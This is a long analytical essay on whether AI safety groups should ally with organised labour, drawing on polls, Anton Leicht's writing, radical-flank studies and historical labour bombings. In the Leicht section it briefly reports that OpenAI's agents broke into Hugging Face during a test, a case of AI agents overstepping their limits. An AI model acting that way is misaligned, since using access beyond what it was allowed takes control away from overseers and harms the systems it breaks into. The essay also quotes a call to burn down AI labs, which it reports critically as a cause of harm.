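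Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles. One is the institute's own demand for a prohibition on superintelligence. Others call for off-switches, a ban on systems that replicate or improve themselves, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. For workers, the declaration offers a general promise that AI's prosperity "should be shared broadly" and a rule that decisions about how AI transforms work need democratic support. It says nothing about wages, hours, unions or collective bargaining. Signatories commit only to "the spirit" of the principles, so they can sign easily and would be hard to hold to any specific principle.

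The Future of Life Institute also published a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, taken on 19 and 20 February with a margin of error of 4.7 points (*New Poll*, 2026). In the poll, 80% of respondents, including 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters, preferred a future in which AI serves people and stays under human control, while 10% preferred fast development with few rules. Respondents supported the declaration's prohibition on superintelligence by 69% to 9%.

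These numbers probably overstate the agreement. The first option combined human control with protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies, and few people would choose the alternative, which offered speed and the avoidance of "heavy rules". The result on superintelligence is more informative because it concerns a single demand. But respondents did not have to rank that demand against their pay or their electricity bill, and the Seismic poll suggests it would have ranked lower.

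In the spring of 2026, safety groups signed a letter written by labor that asked Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI law. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, sent the letter with three partners, including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. Forty organizations signed, including the AFL-CIO, SEIU, the Communications Workers of America and the Writers Guild of America West, as well as Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both campaign for rules on advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America added their names after the letter had gone to Congress, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

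The letter concerns workers' rights, discrimination, privacy and surveillance, and doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. By signing it, the Future of Life Institute supported labor on labor's terms, which may build more trust than asking unions to sign the institute's own declaration. But signing alone is unlikely to secure that trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed, and Daniel Boguslaw still counted the group among AI's boosters in September.

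### Where the demands meet and part

Safety groups and labor both want people to stay in charge of important decisions. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers and signed the declaration, said in April that "the human being" should run society, "not a robot and not a chatbot". They also agree that companies should answer in court for the harm their systems do. The declaration would forbid the use of AI as a liability shield, and the AFL-CIO has criticized politicians who want to protect the industry from liability and oversight. The Economic Policy Institute's letter calls for federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, which matters to safety groups because states, especially California, have been quicker than Congress to take up AI bills.

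The differences are clearest in union leaders' own remarks. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* describes an April 2026 press conference where several of them joined Senator Bernie Sanders. Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers wanted the working class to get its fair share and has pressed for a 32-hour week. Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters has asked for a federal rule requiring a safety driver in every robotaxi. Sanders was trying to unite labor leaders behind a moratorium on data centers, but unions are split over it. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO came closest to the language of safety groups when she called a race to advance AI "at all costs" reckless and dangerous. No one asked for a ban on superintelligence in the remarks Axios quotes, although the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute had endorsed one a month earlier.

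The California Federation of Labor Unions has shown the same priorities over time. It supported SB 1047 in 2024, but according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 947* (2026), the bill it brought to the legislature itself in 2026 regulates how employers use automated decision systems. Unions have been willing to endorse safety measures that others write, but they have not yet used much of their own political influence to advance them.

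Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has said that superintelligence "by definition" can replace every human job, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. If he is right, a union that wants its members to have work in twenty years has as much reason to oppose superintelligence as someone who fears extinction.

But they would oppose it for different lengths of time. Most safety advocates would drop their objection once scientists knew how to control such a system, whereas a machine that could do every job would threaten a truck driver's livelihood even if it were perfectly obedient. The declaration avoids this conflict by requiring strong public support as well as scientific agreement. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a freeze enforced by labor could stall research on making AI safe, because workers might fear that it would eventually bring back the systems that displaced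 them. They hope labor movements would learn to distinguish safety research from other AI research.

### Whether organizing keeps people from violence

Supporters of an alliance also say it would make attacks less likely. According to Transformer, political organizing gives people a more structured outlet for their frustration than attempted murder, and if safety advocates stay silent, populists and radicalized individuals will fill the space. PauseAI and Stop AI made a similar claim after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home.

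The main evidence is a comparison with the climate movement, which grew from a few worried scientists into a global cause and told the public for decades that the stakes were existential. Yet oil executives did not face a matching rise in attacks, though Transformer gives no figures for this. The comparison is better evidence that talk of catastrophe doesn't reliably turn people violent. It can't show that the movement's marches and lawsuits prevented attacks, because nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

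The known cases don't settle the question either. The man accused of the firebombing had been on PauseAI's Discord server, and Sam Kirchner had co-founded the group whose member he assaulted, so both had an outlet. These cases don't show that organizing backfires, because organizations that welcome angry and frightened people will have a higher share of them than the general public. The forklift driver accused of burning the Ontario warehouse fits the theory somewhat better, since he acted alone and no union is reported to have taken up his complaint about pay. But he had already used one lawful channel, a lawsuit against an earlier employer.

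How well such an outlet works also depends on what its leaders say. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of a podcast in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the labs and burning them down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that a public that understood the risk would reasonably want to shut the industry down. If a laid-off worker had set fire to a lab that month, reporters could have quoted Sherman, and his work with economic protesters would have made it easier to link the fire to safety advocates.

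The claim is most plausible for organizations that can win something. A union can file a grievance, bargain over a new system or call a strike, and a worker can see whether it got results, while an open chat server only lets an angry person talk. The Luddites broke machines only after lawful means had failed them. Sherman makes a similar point when he says the task is to persuade people that they can make a difference. SB 1047 failed, and a coalition that loses every bill it supports will struggle to persuade people of that.

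The two proposals for an alliance conflict directly on this point. Severance pay, retraining and limits on automation would show workers that lawful pressure gets results, but Sterri and Skjelbred suggest withholding such protections so that workers' anger keeps growing. They expect organizers to turn that anger into a demand for a ban at the right moment. Until then, workers would lose their jobs quickly, with few protections and no victories.

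## The case for keeping safety groups apart from labor politics

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes a newsletter on the politics of AI, doubts that organizers can direct workers' anger at the danger of extinction, as people who favor an alliance with labor assume. He wants experts to settle safety policy with officials and companies. He mostly fears that a popular campaign would produce bad laws, but his reasons matter more if some workers turn to violence.

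### Will jobs crowd out everything else?

In *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (February 2025), Leicht predicts that jobs will dominate the debate about AI. People notice when they or their friends lose work, and the fear of losing it affects how they vote. Politicians are used to promising to protect jobs, so they could reuse old policies as soon as the first alarming headline appeared. Proposals without an obvious link to jobs, such as tests for dangerous behavior in AI models, would then struggle to get attention. Leicht saw an early sign of this at the press conference for Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build computing capacity, where executives promised drastic changes to science and productivity but reporters kept asking about unemployment.

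Events since then have only partly borne him out. In an August 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he discussed the Trump administration's sudden intervention in AI. The administration stepped in after the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, frightened the banks, which went to the Treasury. Concern about jobs was growing at the time, but it did not stop officials from acting on a different danger.

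Talk of job losses may also mobilize fewer people than Leicht expects. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a multi-country study, tested competing political messages about the economic effects of AI. The messages shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less willing to take political action and less supportive of the most extreme petitions. This is also mildly reassuring about militancy, although hearing a message about automation is very different from losing a job to it.

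### Three strategies, and what an attack would do to them

Leicht thinks safety advocates can side with threatened workers, side with the industry, or stay out of the fight. He recommends none of these in the essay because each has drawbacks.

Siding with workers suits advocates who want to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. They could bring their proposals into a popular campaign early, as they did when they sought SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047. But they would then have trouble persuading pro-technology officials that safety rules are compatible with rapid progress. After an attack by a worker, officials who already disliked the rules would have a better excuse to refuse meetings, and some sympathetic officials might refuse too.

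Safety advocates have some reason to side with the industry, since many of them want the benefits of advanced AI and are in that respect closer to the companies than to most unions. In early 2025 some of them hoped that Elon Musk's reported concern about safety would influence the government. But Leicht sees a danger that voters angry about AI will elect a government that rejects the safety agenda along with the industry's. Labor militancy would add a physical danger, because a worker who already considered safety advocates part of the elite might see a group that worked closely with OpenAI as part of the company he wanted to attack.

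Groups that stay out of labor politics would offer technical proposals to both parties and join neither. Leicht objects that politicians have little reason to spend effort on a measure that doesn't help their own cause. Slowing development or creating an international agency would be expensive, and he doubts that private agreement among experts could get either passed. Neutrality also fails if a few organizations side with one party, because the other party will then stop trusting the rest.

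Blame for an attack could spread in the same way. Critics could blame a research institute that has no contact with unions because another safety group had marched with the attacker's union local. Several safety groups have already signed declarations and letters with labor, so the field as a whole can no longer stay apart from it.

These points about attacks are inferences from Leicht's argument. In the 2025 essay he mentions violence only in recounting how the Luddite revolt led to violent protests and military crackdowns. He told ChinaTalk that governments should soften the disruption enough to get through it "without the displaced revolting", but he was describing what voters would tolerate during several years of high unemployment. His essay *Seductive Salience* appeared 19 days after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home and discusses popular anger at AI, but doesn't mention the attack.

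### Why he thinks nobody could steer a movement

Leicht argued more broadly in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a popular movement needs a simple, stable demand, while the right demands for AI safety keep changing with the technology. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, he thinks their demand would now be unworkable. Members tend to treat a change of goal as a betrayal, which makes it hard for leaders to correct course.

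Leicht compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different complaints behind one demand, but whose supporters did not carry over to another cause. AI safety has no single demand of that size, and its supporters can't easily see whether they are winning, because nobody can observe the probability of extinction falling. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, could count deaths and move from seat belts to car design to speed limits. Leicht therefore expects members to drift toward neighboring causes with more popular appeal, such as jobs, inequality or hostility to big companies.

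He applied the argument to a real bill in *Press Play To Continue*, published in March 2026 after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centers. A coalition broad enough to pass such a bill would include people worried about jobs, wealth, the environment and extinction. Almost all of the other causes have more voters and stronger lobbies than extinction does, so safety advocates would lose when the coalition had to compromise.

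The likely compromise is a ban on using AI at work that still allows companies to develop it. Leicht said that 10% unemployment would definitely lead to a pause in deployment, but he was less sure about development. Sterri and Skjelbred fear the same outcome, but Leicht adds that the danger would begin before the ban lapsed. Companies would keep using their best models internally, where outsiders can't observe them, and many of the scenarios that most worry safety advocates begin there. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

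*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Leicht assumes safety advocates will be strong enough to popularize a pause but too weak to influence its terms. It argues that an anti-AI movement is forming anyway, so safety advocates should join it and try to steer it. The Sanders bill gives this some support. It would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect the environment, protect workers from harm and protect people from extinction, so concerns about extinction did survive in a bill with wide populist appeal.

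Leicht agreed that the movement would come whatever he thought of it, but he objected to attaching extinction risk to it. Advocates could have enough influence to damage their own cause but too little to secure an international treaty, the hardest part of any pause to achieve. He considers export controls a poor substitute, since chip production can move to other countries over time. A bill that hasn't passed can't settle the disagreement over how much influence a small partner has, because Congress would probably remove the costliest clauses in the final bargaining.

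### What a movement would cost the experts

Leicht thinks safety advocates have two assets: officials' trust in their experts and a public that already favors regulation. He fears a popular movement would cause them to lose both.

Few people know the technical arguments, so most would form their view of AI safety from the protests they saw on the news. Opponents would blame the whole field for the worst behavior of any protester. Leicht recalls how much the field suffered from the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency magnate who had financed effective altruism. If the same donors paid for both protests and policy research, critics could trace the connection through public grant records. Leicht accepts that loud activists sometimes help moderate groups if the public can tell the two apart, but he doubts that it could here.

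Public support would lose value if it looked manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht believes they did so because the opposition seemed genuine, and that supporters of the moratorium would have dismissed the phone calls against it if a funded campaign had organized them.

Violence is the worst behavior that opponents could attribute to the field. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements at Social Change Lab, says violent acts can bring down a whole movement by tarnishing it, a connection Leicht does not make. Policy institutes would have more to lose from this than street groups, because much of their work depends on access to officials. After the Altman firebombing, however, the street groups took most of the criticism, and no policy institute is known to have lost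 that access.

Leicht accepts some engagement with workers but prefers narrow organizations that can credibly speak for one group on one subject, such as artists on copyright or workers on automation. His model is Encode, which combined its identity as a youth group with a campaign for laws against child sexual abuse images. He argues that people would be less likely to blame safety institutes for the conduct of an organization that was not mainly about AI safety.

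### Which workers?

Even advocates who reject Leicht's advice would have to decide which part of labor to join, because AI has made some union members richer. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers opposes moratoriums on data centers, according to *Should Blue-Collar Workers Care About AI Taking White-Collar Jobs?* (Arnet, 2026). Union members do about a third of the construction work on these centers, and electricians have done especially well. But the AI that runs in the centers may replace writers, graphic artists and software developers.

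Arnet explains the split through two ideas of what a union is for. A union that focuses on its own members' pay and conditions will judge AI by how it affects them, so electricians and welders have reason to support data centers and writers have reason to oppose AI. A union that believes all wage earners share one struggle would ask its electricians to care about a programmer's lost job. He says that solidarity is easier to ask for than to give, and that white-collar workers did not always support blue-collar workers when machines replaced them in the twentieth century.

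The electricians' position has its own weakness, because data centers need many workers during construction but few afterward. Residents are often unimpressed by the jobs. When Ron Gibson told a planning meeting in Indianapolis that the project he supported would bring 300 jobs over three years, the audience kept booing, according to jasmi.news.

Public opinion on data centers has moved against the construction unions. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* reports that opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in March 2026 to 61% in July in Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys. That month, New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the first statewide moratorium. A safety group that backed such measures would please many voters and white-collar workers but offend the electricians and other building trades.

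PauseAI could not avoid conflict with construction unions by talking only about extinction. Developers need data centers to train the most powerful models, so a treaty that stopped the training would also cancel work for electricians. Construction unions have a more direct financial reason than any other unions to oppose what PauseAI wants.

Unions also disagree about how to handle automation. The Teamsters want a human driver in every robotaxi, which would protect drivers but not actors. Shawn Fain's proposal of a 32-hour week for auto workers is compatible with more automation, as long as workers get a share of the time it saves. The Writers Guild accepted some use of AI in 2023 but won limits on it. According to Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, the Guild's contract bars studios from using AI to create original material in place of writers and from requiring writers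 to use it. A safety group that campaigned for the Teamsters' rule would gain drivers as allies, but would give writers and auto workers no particular reason to support it.

Safety advocates who join threatened office workers could end up tied to one party. Leicht's *AI & Jobs* (August 2025) argues that AI most threatens young, urban, white-collar workers, and that they tend to vote Democratic. Republicans could answer that the country is trading office jobs for blue-collar work on AI infrastructure, and some of their voters might enjoy seeing coastal professionals lose out. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his group wants to avoid the kind of political polarization that has affected climate change.

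The split also matters for militancy. Workers losing income to AI have more reason to attack an AI company than electricians paid to build for it, and many of those losing income are freelancers with no union to restrain them. An alliance with a large union might therefore connect a safety group to very few of the people most likely to turn violent. But data centers are the most common target of sabotage threats online, and an attack on a construction site could injure union members. A safety group that had campaigned against the site would then have to explain itself to their union.

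### Why unions might keep their distance

Some of labor's reasons concern whether AI is powerful at all. Leicht observes that many of the people most inclined to criticize AI prefer to see it as a scam. An illustrator can hold that view and still fear for her job, because a studio may replace her with something cheaper and worse. To her, the claim that the same software could end humanity may sound like advertising. Brian Merchant has complained that the extinction story benefits OpenAI and Anthropic. Union leaders who call the heads of the industry "oligarchs", as Axios reported, have little reason to repeat a story that makes AI sound more impressive.

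Extinction is also a poor subject for bargaining. The writers won their protections by striking against employers who could grant them, and a studio can't promise that nobody will build a dangerous superintelligence. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes that employers should have to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it, and that unions should gain new bargaining rights. These measures would be worth having even if AI could never threaten humanity. A union official with a few hours for AI policy could reasonably spend them on rules that members will notice at work. Leicht says a safety movement would struggle because its members can't see their victories, and a union that took up AI safety would have the same trouble.

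Unions may also not want to answer for attacks by other people. This is an inference, since no union leader is known to have given this reason publicly, but recent events support it. The man accused of the Altman firebombing and Sam Kirchner both had links to safety groups, and neither has known links to a union. A union lawyer might therefore conclude that safety groups were the riskier partners. If a union had appeared at a rally with Stop AI shortly before the firebombing, journalists would probably have asked its officers about the suspect, and employers could have raised it at the next contract negotiations.

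Some safety advocates are similarly reluctant. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that in a broad anti-AI alliance, passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm the safety side. He gave the dispute over data centers' water use as an example. Rogers thinks many experts underestimate what the public can understand, and finds some of them rude about it.

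### What staying out would cost

Alex McCoy of Humans First, who disagrees with Leicht, told Transformer that Congress will pass laws about AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that take part will decide what those laws contain. He called Leicht's position "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" of the safety community, and warned that the community's concerns will be left out unless it engages in "capital-P politics".

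Leicht conceded part of this in 2025, writing that safety policy might have to engage with the politics of the day. By April 2026 he was more willing to wait, and in *Seductive Salience* he advises people on all sides to keep issues that need precise rules, including the safety of the most advanced models, out of public attention for as long as possible. He admits that delaying the public's say worries him on democratic grounds, but he thinks elected officials deserve a chance to find a solution before the next presidential election.

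His strongest evidence is the government's response to Mythos, which came without a mass movement. But he doesn't think it produced good rules. He told ChinaTalk that the resulting system focuses too heavily on hacking and makes little sense for biological weapons. He also said that it depended on chance, because banks happened to contact the Treasury. A safety group that relied on private access would have to hope that an official with the power to act became worried about the danger the group wanted addressed.

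Leicht's plan also depends on the popular anger he tells advocates not to encourage. He wants them to use the prospect of harsher, populist laws to push companies into a compromise, but that threat is credible only if other people are organizing. McCoy could reply that if workers' organizations create the pressure, they will expect to set the terms of the compromise, and safety advocates who kept away will have few allies among them.

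McCoy's answer doesn't address violence. Safety groups that joined labor politics would have more say over the law, but critics would also have more ties to cite after an attack. Staying out would reduce that risk without removing it, since critics needed very little to link PauseAI to the firebombing.

Leicht trusts experts, but he told Transformer there is a "huge epistemic gap" between people who think they are on the inside and everyone else. He worried about explaining extinction risk to people who lack the background to judge the argument. "I don't have a solution to it," he said. If a laid-off worker attacked an AI company, an institute that had only ever spoken to officials would have to introduce itself to the public that same week.

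## How violence by a few has affected moderate groups before

Anton Leicht accepts that loud activists sometimes help moderate groups, as long as the public can tell the two apart. Researchers have tested whether this happens in the civil rights, animal and climate movements, with conflicting results. People died in three other historical cases: the Haymarket bombing of 1886, the Los Angeles Times bombing of 1910, and the Unabomber's attacks, which opponents of environmental regulation tried to blame on environmental groups.

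### Contrast and association

A radical flank is the part of a movement that uses or defends more extreme tactics than the rest. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the way a flank raises or lowers support for the movement's moderate groups. He studied donations to seven major civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). Social Change Lab, a protest research group, says he concluded that white donors gave more to moderate organizations such as the NAACP because more radical ones existed. The lab's example of a radical organization is Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which was committed to nonviolence.

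Psychologists describe two ways a radical flank can change opinion of moderates. Through contrast, someone who has just read about a firebombed gate may find a petition for an AI treaty mild and sensible. Through association, the reader groups the petitioners with the attacker and thinks worse of both. The same reader can have both reactions, so the overall effect depends on which is stronger.

Researchers can't tell from donation records whether radicals increase support for moderates. Radicals may turn to extreme tactics because moderates are already winning support, so the tactics would seem to have caused a success that came before them. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who reads about the radicals.

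### What the experiments found

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights with 1,116 participants and one about the climate with 1,656. Participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied. They then read about and rated a moderate group whose description stayed the same.

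The radical animal rights activists blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The radical climate activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

The moderate groups gained support from the comparison. Support for the moderate animal rights group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about radical tactics, and 5.01 among the others. For the climate group, it was 73 out of 100 instead of 69. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The radical animal rights group's tactics reduced its own support by almost a full point on the seven-point scale, about four times what the moderate group gained.

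The radical group's aims made little difference to support for the moderates. Participants were no more or less supportive of the moderate climate group if the radical group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, but their view changed if the radical group threw stones. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders trust a group's actions more than its mission statement. This is mildly encouraging for PauseAI, which has a sweeping demand but peaceful tactics, although the moderate groups in the experiments had modest demands as well as peaceful tactics.

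Simpson and colleagues say their design may favor contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Outside the experiments, someone might hear about an attack in April and meet a campaigner in June, when the details have blurred. The experiments also didn't include anyone trying to persuade participants that the two groups were really one, as several prominent people did after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home. Simpson and colleagues expect such efforts to weaken the benefit to the moderate group and, in the extreme, to reverse it.

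Later experiments have given mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 485 people read a made-up news article about a British protest over university catering, and 455 read one about a campaign against fracking in the United States. The radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one it only reduced support for the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, found that reading about activists who blocked public transportation or damaged infrastructure did not increase support for a moderate climate group. Support for a carbon tax and similar policies fell, and it fell further the more extreme the tactics were.

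That preprint is consistent with earlier work by two of the researchers who found the contrast effect. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, three of them preregistered, on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. People supported a movement less when its activists blocked highways or vandalized property, and in five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of its central cause. Feinberg and colleagues attribute the loss of support to observers judging the tactics immoral and no longer identifying with the movement.

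The two findings are compatible on support for organizations, because a movement can lose sympathy overall while its mildest group gains some. They conflict on support for the cause itself. Simpson and colleagues also asked about climate policy and found no loss of support. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund and colleagues compared reactions to peaceful rallies with reactions to blockades and spray paint among 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK. People disliked the activists but didn't turn against climate action. For a safety group that wants a law passed, support for the cause matters more than a few points of goodwill toward the group.

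### What happened after real protests

The best evidence for contrast outside an experiment comes from Just Stop Oil, a British group whose members climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey 1,741 people before the protests and 1,415 of the same people afterward. The share who supported the goals of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%.

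Ostarek and colleagues published the finding in Nature Sustainability in 2024. Climate Emergency Fund, which funds disruptive climate groups, presents the rise as two million additional supporters in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026*.

A United Nations climate summit took place during the same fortnight, so the rise in support for Friends of the Earth doesn't by itself show that the blockade helped. Stronger evidence is that the people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose most also warmed most to Friends of the Earth, and a link that strong would be unlikely to appear by chance (p = 0.007). The link was weak, though, with a one-point rise in awareness going with a rise of about a tenth of a point in support. Support for climate policy didn't rise with awareness of Just Stop Oil. If anything, it tended to fall as awareness rose among people who were already cool toward Friends of the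 Earth.

Social Change Lab suspects the effect works best in large movements, where people can easily distinguish radicals from moderates. Over 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. AI safety groups can't assume they are that well known.

Street violence in Barcelona had a very different effect on the movement it came from. *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'* (Muñoz and Anduiza, 2019) uses a face-to-face survey of 1,500 residents that was under way in May 2016 when police evicted squatters from a former bank office. Four nights of heavy rioting followed, wounding dozens of protesters and police officers. The squat had ties to the 15-M movement (the indignados), a popular and mostly nonviolent campaign against austerity. Because the riots came as a surprise, Muñoz and Anduiza could compare people interviewed before and after them.

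Sympathy for 15-M fell from 65% to 55%. Muñoz and Anduiza put the drop at about 12 points after adjusting for differences between the two samples. The drop was smallest, about 7 points, among voters for the party closest to the movement. It was more than 15 points among people a movement needs in order to grow, both those who hadn't voted and voters for other center-left parties, who had liked the movement without belonging to it.

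The fall became clear after about five days, and support had not recovered when the survey ended in June. The estimate combines the effects of the riots, the eviction, the police response and the politicians' statements. It is therefore a poor measure of the effect of violence alone, but a fair measure of what happens to a movement after violence, when others react too.

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) compares county voting records in presidential elections with the dates and places of Black-led protests in the 1960s. Democrats gained between 1.6% and 2.5% of the vote in counties near nonviolent protests, especially where police or vigilantes had attacked the marchers, according to PoliSciData's summary. Protests in which the protesters themselves used violence probably moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans in 1968, which may have been enough to elect Richard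 Nixon.

Violence could have been more common in places that were already turning Republican, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of the riots that broke out in April 1968 after the murder of Martin Luther King. Rain kept people off the streets in some cities and not in others, which is close to assigning riots at random. He also found that newspapers wrote about rights after peaceful protests and about riots and disorder after violent ones.

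The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying these results directly to the present, because racial tension was then near its peak for the century and the destruction was far greater than in recent unrest. His research on the 1992 Los Angeles riot found that it moved some voters in a liberal direction on school spending, so violence doesn't always produce a backlash, even within one country.

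### A different movement with the same target

Only two of these studies cover events in which people were hurt. The Barcelona riots injured dozens, and Wasow counts a protest as violent if it had at least 30 participants and caused injury or property damage. Simpson and colleagues described stone-throwing and talk of violence to participants who knew they were reading about organizations for a survey. The Just Stop Oil research covers only disruption, and Feinberg and colleagues studied tactics such as highway blockades and vandalism. None of the studies covers an assassination attempt or an arson that could have killed workers on a night shift. The findings most favorable to moderates therefore come from the mildest tactics, which are much less severe than the attacks safety advocates fear.

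All of this evidence also concerns violence within a single movement. Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth both want less fossil fuel burned. A laid-off animator who set fire to an AI company would share a target with PauseAI but have a different goal, and might never have heard of the group. Simpson and colleagues say the effect on neighboring movements is untested and probably depends on which groups people think of as one movement. If the public saw the animator's attack as part of a dispute about jobs, safety advocates would neither look better by comparison nor be blamed for it. They would be affected only if people thought of everyone who opposes AI as one movement.

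Two of the studies give some indication of how violence affects neighboring movements. In one, Muñoz and Anduiza checked whether the riots had damaged other Barcelona movements. They found no significant change in support for neighborhood associations, the campaign for Catalan independence or the city's anti-eviction movement. The anti-eviction movement is the best comparison for safety advocates, because the riots began over an eviction but other people carried them out. The estimates are too imprecise to be very reassuring, since support for any of the three could have fallen by eight points without the test detecting it. Muñoz and Anduiza also briefly mention an exception for the movement most closely related to 15-M, but the figures they report don't show it.

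Wasow's result suggests the opposite. The Democratic Party didn't organize the riots, and a Democratic president was trying to stop them, but white voters punished the party anyway, presumably because it had sided with civil rights. The party had spent years becoming the rioters' political home, so it resembles a safety group allied with labor more than one that has kept its distance.

### Haymarket, 1886

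On 1 May 1886, several hundred thousand American workers went on strike for an eight-hour day. Two days later, police in Chicago fired on strikers outside the McCormick reaper works and killed at least two. Anarchists called a protest meeting for the next evening near Haymarket Square. As police moved in to break it up, someone threw a bomb. Seven officers and at least four workers died. According to many accounts, several of the officers died from police bullets.

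Nobody ever identified the bomber. The state tried eight anarchists on the theory that their speeches and articles had incited him, and a jury convicted all of them. Illinois hanged four in November 1887, and another killed himself in his cell. In 1893 Governor John Peter Altgeld pardoned the three still in prison and condemned the trial.

The Knights of Labor had the most to lose of any labor organization. Its membership had grown from about 100,000 in 1885 to about 700,000 in mid-1886. Its leader, Terence Powderly, had advised members against joining the May strikes. After the bomb he denounced the anarchists and refused to support clemency for the condemned men, even though one of them, Albert Parsons, had been a Knight for years. Newspapers and employers still treated organizers as anarchists, police in Chicago raided meeting halls and printing shops, and many Knights were angry that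 Powderly had abandoned Parsons. Membership fell to about 500,000 in 1887, 260,000 in 1888 and 100,000 by 1890.

The bombing was not the only likely reason for these losses, because the Knights had other troubles at the same time. Their strike against Jay Gould's southwestern railroads collapsed in the same week as Haymarket. In the fall, Powderly ordered Chicago's meatpacking workers to end a strike, and they got nothing. Employers locked out Knights, blacklisted them and made workers sign promises to leave the organization. Skilled workers resented being organized together with everyone else. Hundreds of thousands of people had joined within a few months, mostly in the hope of quick victories, and they left when the victories stopped.

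Other parts of the labor movement fared better in the same panic. In November 1886, six months after the bomb, Henry George, the unions' candidate for mayor of New York, won about 68,000 votes and finished ahead of Theodore Roosevelt. In December, craft unions founded the American Federation of Labor (AFL), whose members included many of the people who had called the eight-hour strikes. Its president, Samuel Gompers, asked the governor of Illinois to spare the condemned anarchists. The AFL revived the eight-hour campaign in 1890 and had more than 1.5 million members by 1904.

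Haymarket did not cripple the AFL, which suggests that the bomb worsened a decline in the Knights that lost strikes and bad organization would have caused anyway. Historians still disagree about how much weight to give it. The bombing probably did more lasting damage to the anarchists, who lost their leaders and newspapers, and to the eight-hour movement, as many employers that spring took back the shorter hours they had just granted.

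### The Los Angeles Times, 1910

On 1 October 1910, dynamite exploded beside the Los Angeles Times building. The explosion and the fire it started killed 21 of the newspaper's employees. The owner, Harrison Gray Otis, had spent two decades keeping unions out of the city, and he immediately blamed them.

He was right about who had done it. The Iron Workers' union had spent several years secretly dynamiting dozens of bridges and building sites where contractors used nonunion labor. Most of those explosions damaged steel and hurt nobody. James McNamara, who planted the Times bomb and whose brother John was the union's secretary-treasurer, later said he hadn't meant to kill anyone.

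Most union members thought, with some reason, that the charges were false. A private detective hunted the brothers down, and police rushed John from Indianapolis to California without letting him see a lawyer. Something very similar had happened to Bill Haywood of the Western Federation of Miners in 1906, and a jury had acquitted him. The AFL hired Haywood's lawyer, Clarence Darrow, and raised more than $200,000 for the defense. Gompers visited the brothers in jail and told audiences across the country that they were innocent.

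On 1 December 1911 the McNamaras pleaded guilty. James went to prison for life, and John was sentenced to 15 years for another bombing. Gompers said they had deceived him. His enemies said he had either known or chosen not to ask, and newspapers that had mocked the defense campaign could now show that it had supported guilty men. At the end of 1912 a federal jury in Indianapolis convicted 38 union officials and members, including the Iron Workers' president, for their part in the dynamite campaign.

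The AFL as a whole suffered little lasting damage. Its membership grew from about 1.8 million in 1911 to about 2 million in 1914. After the guilty pleas, reformers argued that the country needed to know why workers had turned to dynamite, and in 1912 Congress set up a commission on industrial relations. Congress created the Department of Labor the following year. Unions fared much worse in Los Angeles, where Otis and his allies largely kept them out until the 1930s.

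Socialists in Los Angeles were the first group hurt, though they had planted no bombs. Their candidate for mayor, Job Harriman, had union support and had come first in the primary on 31 October. He was also one of the McNamaras' defense lawyers. His colleagues negotiated the guilty pleas without telling him, and the news broke four days before the final vote. Harriman lost by roughly five votes to three.

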